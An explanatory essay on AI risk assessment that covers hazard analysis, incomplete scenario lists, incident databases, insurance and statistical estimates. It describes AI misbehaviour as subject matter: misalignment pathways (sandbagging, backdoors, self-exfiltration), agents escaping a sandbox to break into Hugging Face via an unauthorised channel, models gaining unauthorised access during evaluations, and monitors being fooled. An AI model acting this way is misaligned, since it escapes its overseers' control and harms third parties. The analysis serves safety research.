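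When AI is involved, the safeguards may not be as separate as they look in the drawing. If the hospital uses the same model to install updates, run the tests and watch the backup, one blind spot in the model could weaken safeguards on both sides of the drawing. An agent with broad permissions might also switch off a safeguard that is stopping it from finishing its task.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. Analysts first state the loss they want to prevent, here a patient getting the wrong dose. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. In this case, a manager sets the rules, the engineer approves updates, the agent installs them, and test results and alarms return to the engineer. For each action, the analysts consider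 whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, take it when it should not be taken, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

Installing an update can cause harm if the agent does it at the wrong time. For example, the agent tests an update at noon and the engineer approves it at four. At six the pharmacy starts recording doses in micrograms instead of milligrams. At ten the agent installs the update, which still expects milligrams, and the screens show doses a thousand times too high. The test was accurate, the engineer read it correctly, the pharmacy had a good reason for the change and the agent followed its instructions. A fault tree made of broken parts would omit this accident. Once the analysts have found it, the hospital can easily prevent it by cancelling an approval whenever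 someone changes the live server.

STPA is probably the best of the four methods for AI. It could also have caught the problem in the sepsis teams, where programmers completed their own modules but nobody oversaw the whole system. But analysts have to diagram how the parts of a system control each other, and AI agents can open channels that aren't in the diagram. Analysts also need to know how each controller represents the situation. They can ask an engineer, but nobody can reliably extract this information from a trained model. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, and a general-purpose model would need a different diagram for each customer.

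### Searching by aspects of the system

All these methods start from a harm or failure that somebody has already thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues propose starting from the system instead, and examining four kinds of "aspects". Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is the information it has about a field. Affordances are what its situation allows it to do, such as using the internet, spending money or contacting other agents. Impact domains are the parts of the world it could affect. Analysts trace paths from aspects to harms, and also work backwards from harms to the aspects that could contribute to them. When they find one hazard, they look for others close to it.

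The hospital's agent can write and run code (a capability), has knowledge of how hospital networks work, holds an administrator's password (an affordance) and works in health care (a domain). Together, these aspects suggest a scenario missing from the earlier diagrams, in which an attacker who takes control of the agent could copy every patient's records. Changing one aspect suggests another scenario. If the agent can also email staff, the attacker could send nurses false instructions that appear to come from the hospital.

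Listing the ways a system could cause harm makes omissions easier to see. If a team has written nothing beside "can contact other agents", a reviewer can ask why. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise AI developers' safety frameworks for concentrating on misuse and a few technical abilities while neglecting combinations of abilities and interactions between systems.

The drawback is the number of combinations. With 20 capabilities, 10 fields of knowledge, 15 affordances and 10 domains, there are 20 × 10 × 15 × 10 = 30,000. At ten minutes each, a team would need 5,000 hours to consider them all, or about two and a half years for one person. The team therefore has to choose which ones to study, and it will be tempted to pick those that resemble scenarios it already knows. The search also depends on knowing the system's capabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that testers who fail to bring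 out a capability have not shown that the system lacks it.

### What an incomplete list does to the total

Let *p* be the yearly probability of a listed scenario and *h* the harm it would cause. The total expected harm is the sum of *p* × *h* over all the listed scenarios, plus *U*, the expected harm from everything the team left out. Because *U* cannot be negative, the sum over the listed scenarios is a lower bound on the total if the estimates for them are right and the scenarios do not overlap.

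Suppose a team lists ten ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe, each with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1 in 1,000. If the company's threshold is 1 in 500, the team can report that the listed scenarios fall below it, but scenarios the team missed could still push the model's total risk above it. If the listed scenarios instead totaled 1 in 100, the model would exceed the threshold regardless of what the team had missed, so the team could decide without completing the list.

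Assessors can overlook scenarios that somebody already understands, and a broader team or a more systematic search can find those. They can also miss scenarios that nobody has imagined, and for these Wisakanto and colleagues recommend allowing an ample margin in the estimate.

A company can roughly estimate how many scenarios it has missed by having two teams make separate lists. Suppose the first team finds 20 scenarios, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team has found two thirds of the second team's scenarios. If it also found two thirds of all scenarios, there are 30 in total. The two teams have 25 between them, so about 5 are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

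This calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. In practice both teams have probably read the same reports, and will list the same obvious scenarios and miss the same strange ones, which makes the estimate of 5 too low. The estimate also doesn't measure how bad the missing scenarios are. The comparison is more useful as a warning, because two lists with little in common are almost certainly both incomplete.

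Another check is to date the list, leave it unchanged and count how many later incidents were on it. This takes longer, but the teams' shared reading cannot distort the result, because the check compares the list with real incidents.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives unlisted scenarios a term of their own. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model is working towards something that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The worry is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions and make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which this could happen:

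1. The model deliberately does poor work across much of the company's safety research.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It hides backdoors in code for later misaligned models to use.
4. It corrupts the training data of later models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.
6. It keeps running inside the company without permission.
7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
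8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Anthropic divides the expected harm from misalignment into three terms. The first covers misalignment that arises naturally in training and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. The second covers natural misalignment that causes harm in some other way, and the third covers misalignment that someone deliberately engineered. Anthropic devotes six claims and about 36 pages of argument to the first term, and about two pages to "Threat modeling is sufficient", the claim that supports leaving the second term aside.

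The main argument for this claim is that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these eight pathways. This is weak evidence, because a company that had overlooked a ninth could honestly make the same argument. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls the list useful and necessary but not sufficient. He compares the problem to testing a model on examples it was trained on. Anthropic built its case with these eight pathways in mind, so its success in dealing with them is little evidence of how it would deal with one it had not foreseen. Some of its safeguards, such as monitoring what the models do, could also catch a model that takes an unlisted pathway, but how often they would do so is unknown.

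The list has changed little since 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot version with nine pathways, the ninth of which was leaking information to sabotage the developer. By February 2026 Anthropic was using the current eight, along with a short section on "other pathways". Models can still leak information, so that risk now belongs with the unlisted pathways unless one of the eight covers it.

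There is also direct evidence that Anthropic's lists have had gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a problem on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and give feedback. Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company thinks the gap very probably did not raise the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it revised its February risk rating upwards and wrote that other unknown problems of this kind are now more likely. Although the gap concerned biological weapons and not misalignment, it is a reason to doubt that a careful search by the same company has found everything that matters.

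Comparing several companies' lists can expose other gaps. For example, misalignment might spread between AI systems while they are in use, perhaps through shared memory. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* finds that Anthropic is the only AI company to have explicitly discussed this risk, in its report on Claude Mythos.

Anthropic's approach is still better than adding up the known scenarios and treating the total as the whole risk, because readers can see the extra term and dispute it. To support that term properly, the company would need something like the comparison of separate lists or a count of the incidents that its earlier lists missed. For instance, if those lists had covered three quarters of the risk, it should raise the listed total by a third.

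### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 can be used to test different kinds of list. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, the company's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

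A list of past events would not have contained this incident, which OpenAI called unprecedented. The legal categories in the EU's code and California's law do include cyberattacks, but a category is much broader than a scenario. A team that reads "cyberattack" may think of a criminal using the model after its release, and test for that. In the Hugging Face incident, the attackers were the developer's own agents, which were being tested for hacking ability before release.

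The break-in also doesn't fit any of Anthropic's eight pathways well. The closest is the fifth, but it concerns a model that copies itself out of the company. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's threat model focuses on intentional harm and leaves out harm an AI causes while pursuing some other goal, which describes most of what happened at OpenAI. Anthropic could fairly reply that its list is for catastrophes, and that this was not one. But a list of catastrophic scenarios should still include this route, because agents that break out in pursuit of an ordinary goal could reach a more dangerous target next time.

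An event tree starting from "the test environment fails to contain the agents" would probably have included the break-in, because the next step is to list what the agents could then reach, and other companies' servers would come up early. But assessors tend to analyse the product and forget the test. Analysts using STPA might have noticed that people who reduce a model's safeguards are relying on the isolation to work. They would have been less likely to foresee the message board, since it was not part of the design.

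The search by aspects looks the most promising. It would combine the ability to find security flaws, the opportunity to contact other agents, and other companies' computers. However, this would have been one combination among tens of thousands, and it is much easier to pick out now than it was in June, so a team might not have studied it.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that on three occasions a Claude model had reached the internet during an evaluation and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The evidence was already in the transcripts, but Anthropic started the review only after it had learned what to look for from another developer's incident.

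## Estimating how often harm happens from thin or empty records

Once the team has written its scenarios, it has to estimate how often each one happens, starting with whatever records exist. Several organisations now collect reports of AI systems causing harm, and have thousands of them. A team can use these reports to check its list of scenarios, but not to work out how often anything happens, and there are no reports of the scenarios that worry people most.

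### The records that exist

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database. Its editors gather news reports, merge those about the same event and give each event a number. They took the idea partly from a catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), they aim to make similar incidents less likely. The database had just over 750 incidents in 2024, and its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026.

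Several other sources depend on the same entries, so an upward trend that appears in all of them is still only one piece of evidence. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts the entries into seven types of risk, and EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) charts those types by year. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* gives yearly totals.

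The OECD's separate *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 17,600 entries in mid-September 2026. Software picks them out of the news and classifies them. The total isn't the number of times AI has hurt someone, because it includes "hazards", the OECD's term for events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. Of the 17 latest entries then, eight were hazards. One was a speech by China's minister of state security about foreign spies using AI, and another was a warning from the UN's human rights chief. Two more covered public calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI development.

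Different records also suggest different dangers. Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026) summarises a study by the think tank RAND, in which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined 713 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and 249 lawsuits from another collection. Misinformation and deepfakes made up 84% of the incidents, but 60% of the lawsuits were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. The incident collection depends on what people write articles about, and the lawsuit collection depends on what leads people to hire a lawyer. An assessor who looked only at the lawsuits would conclude that generative AI mainly threatens copyright holders, while one who looked only at the incidents would worry about fake videos.

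### Why a count is not a rate

The car insurer's base rate was 10,000 claims divided by 200,000 driver-years. Incident databases count incidents, the equivalent of claims, but not how much people use AI. TIME reported that entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, or to 2.25 times as many over the two years. If people used AI five times as much in 2024 as in 2022, reported incidents per use fell by more than half, but if they used it only twice as much, the rate rose slightly. Each developer knows how much people use its own models, but nobody publishes a total for all of them. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that comparison divides by the number of articles rather than the number of uses.

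The number of incidents is also uncertain. TIME attributes part of the increase to greater media coverage, and Our World in Data warns that the totals are probably too low and that the editors keep revising past years. The editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026, over a third more than the 109 added in the previous three months, but Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that such figures partly reflect what the editors were researching. Atherton, who edits the database, saw reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, then searched the local press and worked backwards. As a result, 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Other countries may have had just as many fake campaign videos without anyone looking for them.

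Entries also cover events of very different sizes. In that batch, one entry is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, reportedly involving an AI targeting system, and another is a college graduation in Arizona where an AI system skipped some of the names. A single entry covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake, while two sets of fake airport videos, one supporting a Kosovan politician and one opposing him, have an entry each.

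As with other incident records, it is often unclear what the AI system contributed. For example, one entry concerns a school stabbing in Finland that the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT's help, but the attack might have happened anyway.

The uncertainties from these gaps multiply. Suppose a database holds 40 reports of people who came to harm after following a chatbot's medical advice. Journalists may have heard about between one in ten and one in a thousand such cases, so the true number would be between 400 and 40,000. The advice may have caused the harm in all of them or in only a quarter, which lowers the bottom of the range to 100. If people asked between 1 billion and 10 billion medical questions, the rate of harm is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 25,000. Even with an agreed count of 40 reports, the highest estimate is 4,000 times the lowest.

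Better software for reading the news doesn't close these gaps. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) proposes extracting the AI system, the people at risk and the causes from each report, and using their frequencies to build a probability model. An analyst could then ask, for example, how often hiring systems appear together with badly labelled training data. But these are frequencies among news reports. RAND's 84% means that an incident picked at random from its 713 would very probably involve misinformation or a deepfake, but it doesn't measure how likely a given use of AI is to produce one.

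If the entries are accurate, a count gives the minimum number of incidents that have happened, and nobody can dismiss a scenario as fanciful once it is in the database. Atherton's search in Kosovo was useful for this purpose, although it made the totals harder to interpret.

### How insurers have responded

Insurers should be better placed than journalists to estimate rates, because they know how many policies they have sold and investigate claims. So far, they mostly can't do this for AI. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial. Businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, yet AI doesn't make the top 20 in claims data. Allianz explains that insurers file many AI losses under other headings, such as cyberattacks, product liability or claims against a company's directors. Employees also use AI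 tools without approval, which makes AI's part in a loss hard to trace.

Michael Daum, who runs Allianz's centre for AI claims, thinks the confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but claims data that don't identify AI losses can't show how many are missing.

RAND's researchers read the policy wordings that insurers file with US state regulators and found that insurers differ on whether they cover AI. Some exclude it. Since January 2026, optional standard clauses have let insurers refuse to pay for injury or damage caused by generative AI, though RAND has no data on how many have adopted them. The insurer Berkley filed a broad exclusion that applies to a company's use of AI, its staff training on AI and its public statements about AI. Others, including Munich Re and several specialist start-ups, sell cover for losses such as those from a model's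 errors or bias. The largest group has policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, so whether a customer gets paid depends on wording written before the question arose.

Insurance records give risk assessors little data on AI losses when policies exclude those losses or don't mention AI. Excluded losses give insurers no claims to learn from, and when a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer pays some AI losses without recording that AI was involved.

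Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insurability will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing liability policies cover many AI losses, and cyber insurance also started small but is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is more worried and wants the government to help build an insurance market. The Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, finds that generative AI strains the usual conditions for insurability, mainly because the largest possible losses are excessive.

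Separating ordinary losses from catastrophes resolves much of this disagreement. Abraham and Sharkey's comparison with cyber insurance works well for ordinary losses, such as those from a chatbot that misquotes a price or a hiring tool that discriminates. These losses are frequent and mostly independent of one another, so insurers can learn how often they occur once they start labelling them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly argues that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry shares incident data, but it treats catastrophes as a separate problem. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay.

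Even excellent claims data would not reliably predict how many claims an insurer would face in its worst year. The car insurer could predict its claims to within a few per cent because crashes are mostly independent of one another. RAND warns that many companies depend on the same few AI models, so a single fault could affect all of those companies. If 10,000 insured firms use the same model, an insurer might see a handful of claims a year for a decade and then 10,000 in a week.

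### Pricing disasters that have not happened

American insurers have faced a risk with an empty record before. The attacks of September 11, 2001 caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, and insurers then restricted terrorism cover until the government agreed to share the risk (Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* compares this with AI). Under a law Congress passed in 2002, certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold.

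Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose an AI version of one part of this programme, the annual data call. The US Treasury writes a detailed scenario of an attack that has never happened and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings affected and how long the cloud service takes to recover (up to a week). Each insurer estimates its losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much of them it and the government would each pay.

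The Treasury began the data calls in 2016, and since 2017 all but the smallest insurers have had to take part. At least 90% respond. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version might describe a model-assisted attack on hospitals or a financial crash that trading agents set off.

The idea addresses what *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It would make several hundred companies consider events outside their records, using staff whose job is to estimate losses. It would also give regulators severity figures, which companies rarely publish for AI disasters. Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers could estimate severity without any history of AI disasters, because the damage from an AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack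 would resemble damage they already estimate in other scenarios.

But in a data call, insurers estimate only what a scenario would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion. If such an attack has a 1 in 100 chance each year, the expected loss is about $2.4 billion a year, and if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is about $24 million. Carpenter and colleagues hope that the discipline of underwriting would draw attention away from the least plausible catastrophes. The data call alone seems unlikely to do so, since the Treasury chooses the scenario and an insurer can estimate its cost without thinking it likely.

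Some firms sell models that rate the likelihood of terrorism, and these models met with objections from the start. When the modelling company AIR Worldwide put Washington DC in its highest risk tier, the city's insurance regulator, Lawrence Mirel, complained that such models rely on too little data to quantify human behaviour (Lyon, in *Modelling the unthinkable*). The same complaint applies even more strongly to estimates of AI misuse, because a new AI model can change attackers' capabilities within months.

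Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off further disasters, while the Treasury's scenarios are quite specific. Pricing only one scenario a year would also leave most of a team's list without prices. An experiment still seems worthwhile at this cost, as long as nobody mistakes the resulting figures for estimates of likelihood.

### What a clean record can show

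If a harm has never happened, dividing its count by the number of uses gives a rate of zero, however many uses there have been. That estimate is unreliable after ten uses, but after ten billion it would be at least a reasonable approximation. A simple formula shows how strong the evidence from a clean record is.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent of one another. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run would be a surprising stroke of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at the value of *p* that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time, which they find by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the answer is roughly

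*p* = 3/*n*

When a model has had no failures in testing, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the model is then used a million times a day, the tests can't rule out 300 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the company would need 3 million tests without a failure.

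The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The bound is the highest rate at which a run with no failures would not be very surprising. One failure in 10,000 tests raises it from 3 in 10,000 to about 4.7 in 10,000.

With AI, the calculation is usually too optimistic because its assumptions fail. The tests are rarely independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are really 100 questions, each reworded 100 times. If a model that answers one wording safely nearly always answers the others safely too, the team has learned about as much as it would from 100 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, or up to 30,000 failures a day.

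The tests must also resemble real use. If they leave out the kinds of requests that make up 1% of use, they give no information about 10,000 uses a day. People who want to cause harm are likely to be in that 1%. They keep trying until something works, and then they may repeat it or tell others, whereas the formula assumes that requests are picked at random. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes even ordinary requests a poor sample. When the developer replaces the model, *n* goes back to zero unless the developer can show that the new version is no more likely to fail.

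No realistic number of tests can show that a harm is rare enough if a single occurrence would be catastrophic. To show that the chance of harm is below 1 in a billion per use, a company would need 3 billion independent tests in which the harm never occurred. Some researchers therefore try to extrapolate the rate of rare behaviour from behaviour that is common enough to observe.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of trials

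An upper bound is useful for deciding whether a model might be dangerous, but some calculations need a single estimate. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed one in the 18th century. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without. It follows from assuming that every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first trial. The imaginary trials change the estimate a great deal when there are few real trials and no events, but hardly at all when there are many real trials. For the car insurer, the rule gives 10,001/200,002, which still rounds to 0.05.

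Suppose an assessor wants the chance of an AI catastrophe next year and treats each year as a trial. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, there have been four years without one, and the rule gives 1/6, or 17%. Counting instead from 1956, when the field of artificial intelligence got its name at a workshop, there have been seventy, and the rule gives 1/72, or 1.4%. The estimates differ only because the assessor chose a different year to start counting.

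The assessor could also count uses instead of years. After *n* trials without the event, the same reasoning gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that it happens at least once in the next *m* trials. If people have as many conversations with AI models next year as in all previous years together, *m* equals *n* and the chance is almost exactly one half.

| What counts as a trial | Record so far | Chance of a catastrophe next year |
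|---|---|---|
| A year since 1956 | 70 years without one | 1.4% |
| A year since late 2022 | 4 years without one | 17% |
| A conversation, if next year brings as many as all years so far | None in any conversation | 50% |

None of these starting points is obviously right. The programs of 1956 could not have helped anyone start an epidemic, so most of the seventy years provide very little evidence about today's risk. The same objection applies to starting in 2022, because next year's models will be able to do things that the models of 2022 could not. An assessor who counts only years with models as capable as next year's has no trials. Laplace's rule then gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half, which is the probability it assumes before any data.

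Some statisticians prefer to assume half an event and half a non-event, which makes the formula (*s* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). Four years without an event then give 10% instead of 17%, and seventy give 0.7% instead of 1.4%. Such a small change nearly halves the estimate, so the estimate depends mostly on the formula and not on the record. Laplace's rule is therefore better for showing how little a short record proves than for estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

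### The reference class problem

Choosing between 1956 and 2022 is one case of a general problem. Any event belongs to many reference classes, which may have very different base rates. A 30-year-old who drives a van in Lyon can be grouped with 30-year-olds, with van drivers or with people who live in Lyon. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. A car insurer can follow that advice, and if it chooses badly, it will see the mistake in next year's claims. For advanced AI, the narrow classes are empty, and the classes with statistics are so broad that people can reasonably deny that AI belongs in them.

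*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects base rates that might apply to human extinction caused by superhuman AI, and the resulting estimates can differ widely. One reference class is the arrival of a newly intelligent species, since people often argue that humans could fare as badly beside a superhuman AI as other animals have beside humans. About 67% of the genera of large animals died out shortly after humans arrived, so this comparison gives an estimate of 67%.

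However, humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the others. Half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived. Spreading those extinctions over the eight ape species gives 6.25%, and spreading them over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. Freitas-Groff also included mammals that people introduced to islands, because they too bring new abilities into an established ecosystem. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters did not raise it. So estimates within this one class run from 0 to 67%, depending on whether a superhuman AI is more like the first humans, a typical ape or a plant-eater introduced to an island. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over which comparison fits, and these statistics can't resolve it.

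The other classes add to the spread. These are the estimates for a 50-year period:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a newly intelligent species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
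| Other suggested causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The row for earlier inventions comes from an empty record, since no invention has wiped out humanity. Freitas-Groff used the formula with half an event added, so the result depends mainly on how many inventions are counted as threatening. Seven would give 0.5/8, or 6.3%, and eighty would give 0.6%. Freitas-Groff also calculated the highest rate that would still leave at least a 1% chance of seeing no extinctions, instead of the 5% used before, and the average answer was 31%. Even these figures may be too low, because if an invention had caused extinction, nobody would be here to count it.

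The product row has different weaknesses. Car recalls are not very similar to human extinction, and Freitas-Groff says that deciding which defects count as catastrophic takes delicate judgement.

The result also depends on how one combines the classes. Freitas-Groff's ordinary weighted average of the 50-year estimates is about 4%. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining probabilities, is about 0.03%. It is more than 100 times smaller because it gives very low estimates much more influence. Depending on how one interprets and combines the classes, Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

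Critics of this method call it "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. For example, someone who thinks extinction is quite likely must give a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals. The critics can then argue about that comparison instead of overall impressions.

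Freitas-Groff also points to research on forecasting. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that people usually predict better when they start from similar past cases than when they reason from the details of the case at hand, and Philip Tetlock found that the best forecasters tend to begin with a base rate. This research is a good reason to look at base rates before forming an opinion, but it gives weaker support for any particular number here, because the method has been shown to work on questions where people could roughly agree on which past cases were similar and later check the forecast.

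### What can still be estimated

An assessor can often get firmer numbers by asking narrower questions, such as how often each step leading to a catastrophe occurs. Nuclear engineers found with reactors that several of these steps may have a historical record even when the catastrophe itself has none. Some critics conclude that unstable probabilities for the catastrophe as a whole should not guide policy at all.

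An AI model might help attackers cut off a region's electricity. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose grid operators record about 200 serious attempts a year to enter their networks, and 1 in 50 succeeds. Of the attackers who get in, 1 in 40 reaches the equipment that controls the power, and the operators' emergency procedures then fail 1 time in 20. Without AI, the expected number of such blackouts is 200 × 0.02 × 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years on average.

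There is no historical data on the model's effect. If it triples the number of attempts and doubles the share that get in, the expected number rises to 0.03 a year, or about one in 33 years. If it increases attempts tenfold and triples the success rate, the expected number rises to 0.15 a year, or about one in seven years. The assessor still doesn't know which is closer, but has reduced a vague question about catastrophe to two quantities, the increase in attempts and the increase in their success rate. The assessor may soon be able to tell from police reports and network logs whether attempts are rising, and can use experiments to investigate whether the model helps people get in. The older rates also need checking, since defenders use AI too and last year's attackers may already have had some help from it.

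Developers can measure some harms directly by drawing a random sample from real use. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, with suitable privacy protections, and finds three in which its model gave dangerous medical advice. The estimated rate is 3 in 10,000, with a 95% range of about 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that means between 60 and 880 cases a day. The ends of this range differ by a factor of about 15, compared with 4,000 in the earlier example, because the company knows how many conversations it sampled and doesn't depend on journalists to find the bad ones. The company still has to recognise dangerous advice, and it can't learn from the sample how often the advice injured someone. A sample of this size would also almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in a billion conversations.

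If no step has a usable history, the assessor can report the range across several reference classes and say which class produces each end. Even a wide range is sometimes enough for a decision. Freitas-Groff's lowest overall figure, 1 in 10,000 by 2070, is about 2 in a million a year. If a government accepted no more than a 1 in a million annual chance of human extinction from AI, the whole range would be above its limit, and officials would not have to agree on which reference class is right. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 a year, it would fall within the range. More reference classes would probably not help much then, and the assessor would need evidence about the AI systems themselves.

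## Testing AI systems to produce the missing evidence

When assessors can't estimate a risk from past events, they can test the AI system itself. They can do this before release, repeat a test as often as their budget allows, and try situations that would be dangerous in real life. But a test shows only how the system behaved under the test conditions, and assessors have to work out how much of that behavior would also occur under other conditions.

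### What each kind of test can show

| Kind of test | What testers do | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give the model a fixed set of tasks and score the answers | The model has a capability |
| Red-teaming | Search for ways to make the model or its safeguards fail | A particular failure is possible |
| Misbehaviour rate | Run the model many times in set scenarios and count | How often it misbehaves in those scenarios |
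| Controlled trial | Give the model to some people but not to others, and compare | How much the model helps such people with such tasks |

Benchmarks are usually the easiest tests to run, because a computer can often mark the answers and testers can give every new model the same tasks. A high score is good evidence of a capability if the model got it legitimately. It is harder to tell which capability, because one score probably reflects several, as Touzet and colleagues point out. A model might fail a virology question because it doesn't know the virology or because it misread a diagram, and its score would be the same either way.

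A single success in red-teaming proves that a failure is possible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attack almost immediately. Current models do most of their hard thinking in writing that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that the same attack would be very difficult for them.

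Getting a probability from red-teaming is much harder. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions to get past models' safeguards. In one held in November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. The average participant made more than 1,200 attempts, so if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, nearly everyone who kept trying would have succeeded. Some of the others may have given up early, but the 2.8% is clearly an average over people who succeed again and again and people who hardly ever do, so an assessor can't use it as the chance that a particular attacker will succeed.

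### From a score to a risk

Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks in a benchmark on breaking into computer networks. The risk still depends on the attackers, the defences and the damage. If attackers make 100 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success causes €1 million of damage, the expected loss is €1 million a year. With the same benchmark score and damage per success, but 10,000 attempts a year and a 10% success rate, the expected loss is €1 billion a year. The assessor must then subtract the baseline risk, which is the loss expected without the model.

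Benchmarks can also favour the skills that are easiest to mark. METR found that agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress is easy to check. The agents did significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Someone attacking a well-defended network needs those skills too, so a benchmark without a defender could make a model look more dangerous than it is.

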